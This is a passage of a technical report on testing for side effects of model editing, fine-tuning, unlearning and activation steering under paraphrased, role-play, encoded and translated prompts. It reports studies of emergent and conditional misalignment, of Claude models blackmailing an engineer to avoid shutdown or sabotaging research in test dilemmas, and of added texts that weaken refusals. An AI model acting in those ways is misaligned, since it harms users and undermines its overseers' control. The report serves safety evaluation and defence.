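These scores probably overstate the side effects. The noisy inputs lie close to the edited prompt, and the model's response to some of them should change too, so even a perfect edit would not score 100. Also, nobody can type these inputs, and a shift in activations may not change the answer. The method is better suited to finding regions worth testing with real prompts than to deciding whether an edit is acceptable.

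### Hidden instability

The formula for a(k) also shows why small side effects are hard to avoid. An edit leaves an unrelated fact completely unaffected only if a(k) is exactly zero, which will rarely happen by chance. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* that least-squares edits generally cannot separate the target from unrelated activations. The interference accumulates with each edit, but the usual success and locality scores for a single edit may not reveal it.

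Small shifts in unrelated values can add up quickly over many edits. Suppose each edit shifts an unrelated value by 1% of the size of an intended change. One such shift will rarely alter an answer. After 2,000 edits, the expected total is roughly 45% of an intended change if the shifts are in random directions (0.01 × √2000), and 20 times the intended change if they are all in the same direction.

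Gu and colleagues try to detect the problem early by varying the meaning of prompts in controlled ways and measuring how uncertain the model's answers become. They found that uncertainty consistently rose after editing, both with least-squares methods and with other methods that change the weights. Higher uncertainty can show that an answer has become easier to overturn, for example by a new framing or the next edit, even if the answer is still correct.

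A tester checking a series of edits to a model should keep the version from before the first edit and compare every later version with it. If the tester compares each version only with the previous one, every individual change may stay within the tolerance even though the total change exceeds it.

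## Fine-tuning and unlearning under transformed prompts

The request to edit Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue specifies a subject, a kind of fact and a new answer. A fine-tuning request usually consists of thousands of example replies, which do not specify what else should change. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on conversations in which the assistant declines to set drug doses for individual patients. The examples leave open whether the model should still quote the maximum dose printed on a leaflet.

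### Writing the scope as a list of behaviors

The two conditions that Yao and colleagues set for a successful edit fit fine-tuning poorly. The in-scope condition needs a single new answer. The out-of-scope condition requires identical outputs, but fine-tuning can shift wording almost everywhere. A more workable way to state the scope is to list behaviors, each with the relation it must satisfy and a reference to judge it by. The hospital's list might look like this:

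| Behavior | Required relation | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to set a patient's dose | Same decision in a paraphrase, a role-play or a later turn | The hospital's request |
| Quoting the dose on a leaflet | Same figure as before, with or without a transformation | Original model |
| Giving harmful advice on other subjects | No more often than before, with or without a transformation | Original model |
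| Tone and length | May change | None |

Another hospital might want the model to stop quoting leaflets too. The developer has to decide such cases before testing, because otherwise any result could be called intended.

The third row concerns a rate. Let r_f(T) and r_g(T) be the shares of harmful replies from the original and fine-tuned models when the prompts carry transformation T. The requirement is

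r_g(T) − r_f(T) ≤ m

for every T on the tester's list, including no transformation at all, where m is the acceptable increase. A side effect depends on framing if the model meets this requirement on plain prompts but not on transformed ones. For leaflet doses, the tester should compare individual answers instead of rates.

### Earlier edits belong on the list

If someone has already edited the model, the list should include those edits, because later training can undo them. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) compared edited models before and after further fine-tuning, across 254 configurations. Most of the fine-tuning used commonsense questions unrelated to the edits.

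The largest drop they highlight came after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 7B. The success rate on zsRE fell from 93.23% to 50.45% after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Fine-tuning all the weights reduced it further, to 24.36%. But in GPT-J, full fine-tuning left the same number of AlphaEdit edits almost intact, with a success rate of 98.98%, so a developer can't assume that a result for one model applies to another.

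Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are vulnerable to fine-tuning because they are stored in little-used directions, where changes barely affect the fine-tuning loss, so nothing in the training protects them. Freezing the edited layers is not a reliable defense, since fine-tuning only the other layers removed more edits than fine-tuning every layer.

Some edits that had failed began to work after fine-tuning. With 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL, full fine-tuning raised the success rate from 77.85% to 81.22%. These rates measure success on the edited prompts themselves, so they don't show how many of the surviving edits would also work in a role-play.

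### Emergent misalignment

A list of behaviors can cover only what its author thinks of. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior produces worse behavior in many other situations.

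*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. These controls suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered, and that training on teaching examples was safe.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that some models that had passed this kind of test failed when the prompts resembled the training data. They asked eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and sampled 100 answers to each. They then repeated the questions with added framing, such as an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, or a statement that the user was preparing materials for a class.

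| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned answers, plain | Misaligned answers, framed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% (Python string) |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% (Python string) |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% (Python string) |
| Insecure code for educational purposes | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% (class materials) |

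The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the Python template, so the violation seen after fine-tuning was not inherited. For the class materials, the control was GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on secure code, which gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the frame. This suggests that the insecure examples, rather than fine-tuning on code in general, caused the effect. The effect was very weak in GPT-4o, which gave 0.3% misaligned answers in the class frame.

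The extra chat training greatly reduced the rate of misaligned answers, but a small test could easily miss the 0.41% that remained. If the answers are independent, a tester who samples 100 of them with the Python template has about a 66% chance of seeing no misaligned answers (0.9959¹⁰⁰) and could wrongly conclude that the training had eliminated them.

The transformation can also change the prompt's subject. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA matched the original model's, so that benchmark did not detect the misalignment.

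Averaged over the eight questions, the rate of misaligned answers with the Python template rose as the share of insecure code in the training data increased. On one question, an offer to grant the model a wish, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell.

### When the prevention becomes the trigger

Some developers try to prevent emergent misalignment with inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that makes the bad behavior expected, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. They leave the instruction out when people use the model.

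Dubiński and colleagues tried this on GPT-4.1 with 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 harmless examples. The added instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked each model its name, using an unusual answer format from the 90 questions. Without the instruction, the inoculated models almost never answered "Hitler", while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the instruction, the inoculated models answered "Hitler" nearly every time.

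Other instructions also led the model to claim to be Hitler. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across copies of the model that differed only in random seed. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" produced substantial rates. A directional relation would catch this, since telling a model not to adopt a character should not make it more likely to adopt one.

Models trained without inoculation showed no consistent pattern on the same instructions, which suggests that the effect came from the inoculation rather than the wording of the test prompts.

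Inoculation led to fewer misaligned answers when the model trained on replies it had written itself. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, when the training instruction was repeated, GPT-4.1 gave 11.6% misaligned answers after training on its own replies and 21.6% after training on another model's. After training on its own replies, it gave no misaligned answers under similar or opposite instructions.

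The training data are the best place for a tester to look for frames. A generic quiz-show role-play might have missed all of these effects because it shares little with a Python template or a fishing trip. The tester can take system prompts, answer formats and recurring subjects from the training set, attach them to unrelated questions, and run the resulting prompts on both the original and fine-tuned models.

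### A wanted change that stays close to the test

The opposite failure is a narrow change where the developer wanted a broad one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, including one where the model could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. The researchers fine-tuned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and averaged the rate of misbehavior over three such tests.

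| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with replies that explain the ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger version of the previous set | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in a separate automated audit. Training on the advice dataset did better in that audit, even though its conversations put the user, not the model, in the dilemma. The audits measured how much each trained version changed from its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Without the audit, the training in the last two rows would have looked equally successful.

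The advice dataset's effectiveness depended heavily on the quality of its replies. In the final step of building it, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the company's written principles more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, misbehavior rose to 19%.

They also ran something close to a metamorphic test on Claude Sonnet 4. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, they replaced the name "Claude" with randomly chosen names. The model misbehaved significantly more often under the other names, although the name should not have affected its behavior. They suggest that the model partly stops acting as the character its safety training shaped. They tested only the finished model, so the result can't show whether safety training created the gap or narrowed one that already existed.

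Models trained on documents about Claude's principles showed a related gap. They reported different beliefs when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model that is supposed to be Claude should give the same answer to both questions.

These experiments used older models, but the problem remains. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The note sets out Anthropic's research priorities and is not a controlled comparison of model versions.

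Training on a test also makes the test less useful afterwards. A team that generates paraphrases and role-plays to find failures will be tempted to add them to the training data, but it should keep some types of transformation out of training entirely. New examples of a type the model was trained on can't show whether the change carries over to other types.

### Unlearned facts in other wordings and formats

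For in-scope unlearning prompts, a model that was never trained on the facts is a better reference than the predecessor, if the tester has the resources to build one.

In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hossain and Kagal (2025) used editing methods to make Llama 2 7B forget 10% of TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. They tried three replacement answers: the word "dummy", a wrong answer and a polite evasion. ROME with "dummy" passed their forgetting test but scored 0.153 on other knowledge, compared with 0.614 for the reference model. WISE, which stores edits in a side memory, scored 0.610 on other knowledge with "dummy" but failed the forgetting test. Its edits did not take effect when the model wrote out its answers.

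Their forgetting test counts a p-value above 0.05 as success, although a non-significant difference from the reference does not establish equivalence.

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small open models invented facts, some to keep and some to forget. They built a reference by repeating the training without the facts to forget. They then produced 820 unlearned models with several methods and tested them on paraphrases that neither training nor unlearning had used.

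Methods that train on particular sentences suppressed mostly those sentences. Between 77% and 87% of the resulting models still retained the facts they were meant to forget when the wording changed. Methods that directly reverse changes in the weights generalized better to paraphrases but damaged facts the models were meant to keep.

Many of the failures would have passed a common test, which compares an unlearned model with the retrained reference on the wordings used in training. Models that did well on this test still gave the facts they were meant to forget, in new wordings, about 17 times the probability that a model that had never learned them would (a gap of 2.82 in the natural logarithm).

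To detect retained facts without a retrained reference, Yang and Yeung go back to the model from before any of the invented facts. Let L_C and L₀ be the losses of the unlearned model C and this earlier model on a paraphrased fact. A lower loss means that the model finds the fact more probable. For each fact, they calculate

Δ = L_C − L₀

and compare the results with Δ for similar invented facts that no model ever learned. Suppose a forgotten fact has a loss of 8 in the earlier model and 5 in the unlearned one, so Δ = −3. If Δ is close to 0 for the facts that no model learned, the unlearned model probably still knows the fact. General damage from unlearning tends to raise both values, so it is less likely to look like forgetting.

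This test can work only with enough comparison facts. With four facts to forget and four for comparison, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. That is too large to be significant after correction for the 16 to 20 models in each group, so the test excluded none of the 820. With 16 comparison facts, the smallest possible p-value fell to 1/4,845 and the test excluded 498.

On a separate set of models with known status, the test rejected all 45 that still had the facts and accepted 44 of 45 retrained references. Passing is still weak evidence of forgetting, because only 28% of the unlearned models that passed were equivalent to models that had never learned the facts, within the variation between retrained copies.

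Changing the prompt's format can also bring back the original fact. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited models to associate an athlete with a different sport, using the prompt "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". They then asked for the sport in a multiple-choice question and scored the old and new answers separately, which matters because a model may stop giving the old answer without adopting the new one.

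Changes to the layers that look up facts held up better in the new format than changes to layers chosen for their effect on the output. The study mainly compared the changed models with one another. For its CounterFact tests, it also used the original models to select facts they already knew, so if a changed model didn't give the old answer, it was unlikely to be because the original model never knew it.

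Testers could also translate the prompt into another language. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that prompts in languages with little training data can make models produce unsafe content. That evidence concerns safety training, and a model that declines to answer in English may still hold the information. As with a cipher, the tester should first confirm that the original model could answer in that language.

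### How far the loss spreads

Unlearning can also remove knowledge that the developer wanted to keep. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) studied how this loss changes with distance from the target. They identified 584 topics from WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on subjects relevant to bioweapons. For each topic, they ranked about 1,000 Wikipedia articles by similarity and had Claude Sonnet 4 write questions from them, 352,961 in total.

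For topics c at distance d from the target, the measure is

R(d) = average of [accuracy of f on c − accuracy of g on c].

Plotting R against d gives a curve instead of a single locality score. Rinberg and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B Instruct with versions of it produced by eight unlearning methods, so every result measures change from the original model. All eight versions lost the most accuracy near the target. Under ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance from the target, while TAR and GradDiff caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier evaluations of the same methods on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, had reported only minimal losses.

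Scores dropped much more on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same or neighboring topics. Rinberg and colleagues interpret this as suppression of particular wordings. That fits the paraphrase results, but some of the gap may be desirable. For example, the articles closest to the 2001 anthrax attacks include one on the bacterium itself, which doctors need to know about. Without a list of which neighboring topics the model should forget, a small drop on those topics could mean either incomplete unlearning or good locality.

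As unlearning continued, accuracy under the method RMU fell steadily, whereas under ELM it dropped sharply and then partly recovered. A tester's ranking of the methods could therefore depend on which checkpoint they examined.

B or C is the correct answer to about 82% of the questions. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this does not affect the comparison because both models see the same questions, but that holds only if unlearning doesn't change how the model guesses. A model that knows nothing scores 44% by always choosing C and 10% by always choosing A, so a switch from C to A would look like a large loss of knowledge. Shuffling the options and requiring the model to choose the same answer in every order would reveal such guessing.

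The points on the curve are also less independent than the number of questions suggests, because the same question can appear near one topic and far from another. On average, each question counts at about eight distances. A confidence interval should group these repeats for the same reason it should group paraphrases of one source prompt.

### Choosing the words to change

Most of the tests so far depended on someone knowing which frame or paraphrase to try. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, used the model's own sensitivity to choose. They fine-tuned small models to classify film reviews, news articles and software issues, then generated tests in three steps:

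1. They masked each word in turn and measured how much the model's prediction changed, a method called occlusion.
2. A larger language model weakened the most influential word, for example by changing "superb" to "good", or inserted a distracting word elsewhere.
3. Automatic checks rejected texts whose meaning had shifted or that read unnaturally.

The checks removed most of the apparent failures. When the tool deleted the most influential word from film reviews, one model, DistilBERT, changed its label in 17.57% of cases. After the checks, 1.71% remained as valid failures.

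People then judged 383 pairs of original and altered texts. A test was valid if the correct label stayed the same and the text was fluent.

| How the tool changed the text | Valid tests |
|---|---|
| Language model weakens a word | 74.1% |
| Language model inserts a word | 41.3% |
| Code adds a word at the start | 23.9% |
| Code deletes a word | 19.3% |
| Code inserts a word at random | 8.6% |

Most of the invalid tests in the last row failed on fluency, since 81.0% of those texts kept the right label. But a fluent test can still be invalid. One of the paper's sample tests changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". This passes the automatic meaning check, but a reader could reasonably change the label from positive to negative.

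Using explanations to choose which word to change helped less than having the language model rewrite it. Having the model weaken a word chosen by occlusion produced valid failures in 4.63% of cases, compared with 3.91% for a word chosen at random. Deleting the word instead produced valid failures in 1.48% of cases, averaged over both ways of choosing it.

Chen and Besenk tested only the finished classifiers, so the classifiers' failures can't be attributed to fine-tuning. The models may already have relied too heavily on single words before it. The classifiers that output class probabilities also had a new output layer for the task, so their pretrained versions could not have served as direct references. For an updated classifier, the previous release could serve as the reference.

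If the tester finds influential words using only the new model, the tests will target that model's weaknesses and may make the old model look more robust than it is. Generating half the tests from each model and running both models on all of them would make the comparison between old and new fairer.

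## Activation interventions under transformed prompts

The hospital that wants a model to decline to set patients' drug doses could steer the model's activations instead of changing its weights. It could then turn the intervention on or off for each prompt, which makes testing easier. However, a transformed prompt can change how much steering the model receives even when the question stays the same, for example because the prompt is longer.

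### Adding a steering vector

The usual recipe starts from pairs of texts that differ in the behavior to be changed. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used multiple-choice questions in which one option expresses a trait and the other does not. They gave the model each question x twice, once with the trait's letter y₊ as the answer and once with the other letter y₋, and recorded the activations a at that letter in one layer. The steering vector is the average difference:

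v = (1/n) · Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ₊) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ₋)].

To steer the model, they added the vector at the same layer to the hidden state h, the list of numbers that represents a token there:

h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the trait. Tan and colleagues chose the layer by trying every layer on separate data.

Averaging cancels differences that vary from pair to pair, but consistent differences stay in v. If most of the hospital's examples of declining a request are about painkillers, the vector may also push the model toward the topic of painkillers. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this problem by drawing about 90% of their examples from one group of topics. The resulting vector pointed largely in the topic's direction (cosine 0.849), and a combined score for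 effect, relevance and fluency fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

The individual differences can also point in many directions, so their average represents few of them well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the differences point in similar directions. A tester can check whether they do before running any test prompts.

### Removing a direction

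Another intervention removes a direction from the hidden state. If v̂ is v scaled to length 1, then v̂ᵀh measures how much of the direction h contains, and full removal gives

h′ = h − (v̂ᵀh)v̂.

Suppose v̂ = (1, 0) and two prompts have the hidden states (4, 3) and (0.5, 3). Adding 2v̂ gives (6, 3) and (2.5, 3), a change of 2 for both prompts. Removing the component along v̂ gives (0, 3) for both, a change of 4 for the first prompt and 0.5 for the second. So if a role-play framing makes the direction more active, removing it changes the hidden state more, even though the intervention is the same.

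### How the prompt changes the dose

Adding the same vector can have different effects on different hidden states. Later layers typically rescale the hidden state before using it, so its direction matters more than its length. If αv has length 2 and is at right angles to the hidden state h, adding it turns h by about 27 degrees when h has length 4, but by only about 6 degrees when h has length 20. Xenos and colleagues compensate by making the strength proportional to the length of each token's hidden state.

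The effect also depends on which tokens receive the vector. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used very different maximum strengths for four common choices:

| Tokens that receive the vector | Gemma | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

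A steering coefficient α is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports which token positions were steered. Steering every prompt token adds the vector 12 times for a 12-token question, but 200 times when the same question is part of a 200-token role-play prompt. A changed answer could then come from the extra additions rather than the role. Steering only the question's tokens in both prompts keeps the number of steered tokens equal. Replacing the role-play with neutral text of the same length provides another check.

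### Whether earlier turns are steered

As *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) explains, steering one token can influence later ones because they attend to its altered representation. Models keep intermediate values from earlier tokens in an attention cache to avoid recomputing them. If a tester switches steering off before the last question of a conversation, the steered values remain in the cache, and any replies the model wrote while steered remain in the text. A report on a multi-turn test has to specify whether the final question was run with those cached values and those replies in place.

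| Text of earlier turns | Cached values of earlier turns | What the final answer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Written live by the steered model | Steered | Steering left on for the whole conversation |
| Fixed script | Steered | Steering of the history and the final turn |
| Fixed script | Unsteered | Steering of the final turn alone |

For the control, the tester should recompute the whole history with α = 0.

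Studies disagree about how much the effect of steering builds up. *VERS* (2026) describes a test that steered a reasoning model at every paragraph break. The effect did not fade over the answer, repetition fell, and the edited values in the cache changed later tokens very little. But the test used one long answer rather than a conversation, and the vector was not applied at most tokens.

Xenos and colleagues tested steering methods over 20-turn conversations. Their own method kept a joint score for effect and fluency of 80%, while other steering methods drifted. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared three ways of steering a 70-billion-parameter Llama model away from dismissive replies. Two of them differed in a way that a single-turn test would have missed. With one, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose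 from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn, while the other stayed stable.

### Using the strength as a dose

Setting α to zero gives the original model f for the four-output design, and intermediate values of α show how a change develops. A side effect that grows steadily with α is more convincing evidence than a single changed answer.

A large enough activation change in any direction will disturb a model, so the tester also needs random vectors of the same length for comparison. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions for both kinds of vector in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

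| α | Steering vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| 25 | 0.117 | 0.065 |
| 30 | 0.170 | 0.095 |
| 40 | 0.303 | 0.181 |

The random vector caused more than half as much divergence as the real one at every strength, so much of the divergence was not specific to the chosen direction. At α = 20, accuracy on MMLU fell from 42.3% to 40.0%, which was not significant on 1,000 questions. The divergence was visible at strengths well below any at which damage could be confirmed on the benchmark.

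The steering column almost exactly follows 0.00019 · α². KL divergence is zero at α = 0 and can't be negative, so its curve starts flat and then bends upward. Halving the strength would cut this side effect to a quarter. Because the curve rises on both sides of zero, a straight line fitted to a sweep from −40 to 40 could have a slope near zero despite large changes at both ends. The slope suits measures that can move in either direction, such as a refusal rate, but the tester should still plot the points.

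### A sweep over source and follow-up prompts

For the hospital's steering vector, the test could proceed as follows:

1. Find the range of α in which the model still writes normal text. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) warns that small increases in strength can make generation fail completely.
2. Choose several values in that range, including zero, and fix the steered positions.
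3. Run every source prompt and its follow-up at every value, without adjusting α for the transformation.
4. Repeat the sweep with random vectors.

Let m(α, x) be the share of replies to prompt x that decline to answer. The effect of steering on that prompt is

D(α, x) = m(α, x) − m(0, x).

For an out-of-scope prompt, both D(α, x) and D(α, Tx) should be close to zero. It isn't enough for them to be equal, because a consistent side effect could also make them equal. For an in-scope prompt, both m(α, x) and m(α, Tx) should reach the level the hospital requires.

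These invented results show why the tester needs the whole curve:

| α | Sets a patient's dose, plain | Sets a patient's dose, role-play | Quotes a leaflet, plain | Quotes a leaflet, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| 1 | 60% | 35% | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 90% | 80% | 3% | 31% |
| 3 | 95% | 92% | 15% | 60% |

The percentages are the share of each kind of request that the model declines. On plain prompts, α = 2 looks like a good choice because the model declines 90% of requests to set a dose and almost no leaflet questions. In the role-play, the same strength makes it decline 27 percentage points more leaflet questions than it did unsteered. The vector still makes the model decline requests to set a dose in the role-play, but this takes a higher α than on plain prompts, and refusals of leaflet questions start to rise at a lower α. If the hospital allows those refusals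 to rise by at most 5 points, even α = 1 fails in the role-play.

### Steering the target under new prompts

Tan and colleagues ran a sweep of this kind on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They used seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the difference between the model's scores for the two answer letters. They called the slope of this difference against strength "steerability". They then changed the system prompt or added a sentence to the user's message, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans", and measured the slope again with a vector computed from other prompts.

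Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts also tended to be easy to steer with the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the effect, so it would still be 1 if every slope halved. Steering was weaker on average under the new prompts, especially for Qwen, and several behaviors transferred poorly.

The added sentences encouraged or discouraged the trait, so they changed the prompts' meaning, and the unsteered answers could rightly change too. The experiment tested only whether the vector still pushed in the intended direction and did not measure side effects.

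Averages also hid failures on the original prompts. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half of the questions. The effect often depended on whether the option expressing the trait was labeled A or B, although Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when computing the vector. Swapping the two labels is a simple metamorphic test, since it should not change which answer steering favors.

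Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, used prompts closer to the transformations in this report. They chose one steering strength for each method on ordinary prompts, then kept it fixed while they added a role, changed the template or encoded the text in Base64, which rewrites it as letters, digits and a few symbols. The scores below are the average probability of the target answer under CAA, a steering method that uses the average-difference vector.

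| Model and task | Unsteered, plain | Steered, plain | Steered, role | Steered, Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, hallucination | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Llama 2 13B, refusal | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 7B, refusal | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that steering is brittle, particularly under Base64. But their main comparison has no unsteered scores for the transformed prompts. All 16 Base64 results for the two tasks lie between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing between two options would produce, so the models may have been unable to read the questions. Likewise, the role may have raised Llama 2 13B's score even without the steering vector.

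Their robustness measure, the transformed score divided by the plain one, adds to the problem. Of eight combinations of model and method on the refusal task, only Gemma 7B with CAA passed. Its score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, a ratio of 0.83. Llama 2 7B fell from 0.77 to 0.51 and failed with a ratio of 0.66, although its final score was slightly higher than Gemma's. A vector that did nothing could have a ratio of 1. Subtracting the unsteered score from the steered score for each prompt would avoid this.

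### Side effects that grow under transformation

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) included the missing control by comparing each steered score with the unsteered model's score in the same language. They tested prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the target concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B, and each cell gives the English result first and then the average for the other languages.

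| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction, no steering | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Average-difference vector | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 |
| FLAS | 1.06 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.28 |

The average-difference vector had the same effect on the target in other languages as in English, but its side effects more than doubled. A tester who checked only whether steering still worked after translation would have missed this. Of the 13 methods compared, 11 reduced relevance more outside English than in English, and nine reduced fluency more. FLAS, which steers with a separate network, had much less effect on the target outside English and reduced relevance slightly less.

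*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of side effects that plain prompts don't reveal. Goyal and Daumé steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The steering was not meant to change refusals of harmful requests. They tested the steered and unsteered models on 100 harmful requests, first alone and then with each of 25 added texts designed to weaken refusals. A safety score of 1 means no harmful replies. Each change is given as a range across five steering methods, all adapted to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

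| Model | Plain, unsteered | Change from steering | With added text, unsteered | Change from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama 3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

The added text weakened refusals even in the unsteered models. After subtracting this effect, safety still fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. The plain prompts gave misleading results for Gemma 2B, since every method appeared to make the model slightly safer.

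Goyal and Daumé looked for an explanation in Qwen 7B's activations. With the added text, harmful requests had hidden states close to those of harmless ones, so a vector that made the model more likely to answer harmless requests would also make it more likely to answer these. They saw the closeness in a two-dimensional projection, which can hide differences along other directions. They had also chosen the steering strength using only plain prompts.

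They found a similar pattern when they steered models to rely more on supplied text that contradicted what the models had learned. Steering largely preserved answers to questions asked without supplied text, but made the models easier to mislead with irrelevant passages.

### What studies without transformed prompts add

Other studies measure more kinds of side effects, but without testing the same question in different forms. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, scored 67 behaviors in three models while steering one behavior at a time. They used five steering strengths, four replies per strength and 96 prompts, ranging from coding requests to emotional complaints, and fitted a slope for each prompt.

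Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviors showed a significant side effect after false-discovery control. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Many effects were asymmetric. Steering one model toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

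The angle between two steering vectors, which testers sometimes use to predict whether one behavior will affect the other, cannot capture this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions. Steering with a vector nearly at right angles to the refusal direction did not reliably leave refusals intact. The hospital should therefore measure the effect on leaflet questions directly rather than infer it from the angle.

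In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) found that removing directions had asymmetric effects. They identified two directions for each of five categories of refused request, such as copyright and deception, and projected them out. They then measured how much the model's preference for refusing over complying changed, in log-probability.

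In Llama 3 8B, removal shifted this preference by an average of 4.06 in the chosen category and 3.71 in the others. Random directions had an effect 319 times smaller. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the directions for deceptive requests strongly affected refusals of sexual and harmful content, but removing the directions for those two categories had little effect on refusals of deceptive requests. Sharma and colleagues saw broadly similar patterns among categories of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. These comparisons were between categories of a single behavior, so they don't show that changing refusal alters sycophancy.

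Some of the spread was probably unavoidable, because the removed directions still contained the general difference between refusing and complying, and removing that difference affects every category that shares it. Sharma and colleagues took it out of the directions only when measuring how much the categories overlapped.

A model's earlier training may also affect what steering changes. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compared steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs as intended in the pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones, and aggregate scores hid the difference. Raedler, Li and colleagues, who wrote the paper, hypothesize that fine-tuning squeezes activations into fewer directions, which entangles unrelated behaviors. A vector that passed its tests on a pretrained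 model therefore needs testing again after fine-tuning.

Aggregate scores can also combine harm with improvement. *SteeringSafety* (2025) examined 990 results on benchmarks outside the steering target and found that 515 got worse, 343 improved and 132 did not change. The harmful changes were larger and made up 84.3% of the sum of squared changes.

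## Faults that fixed relations miss, and methods that search for them

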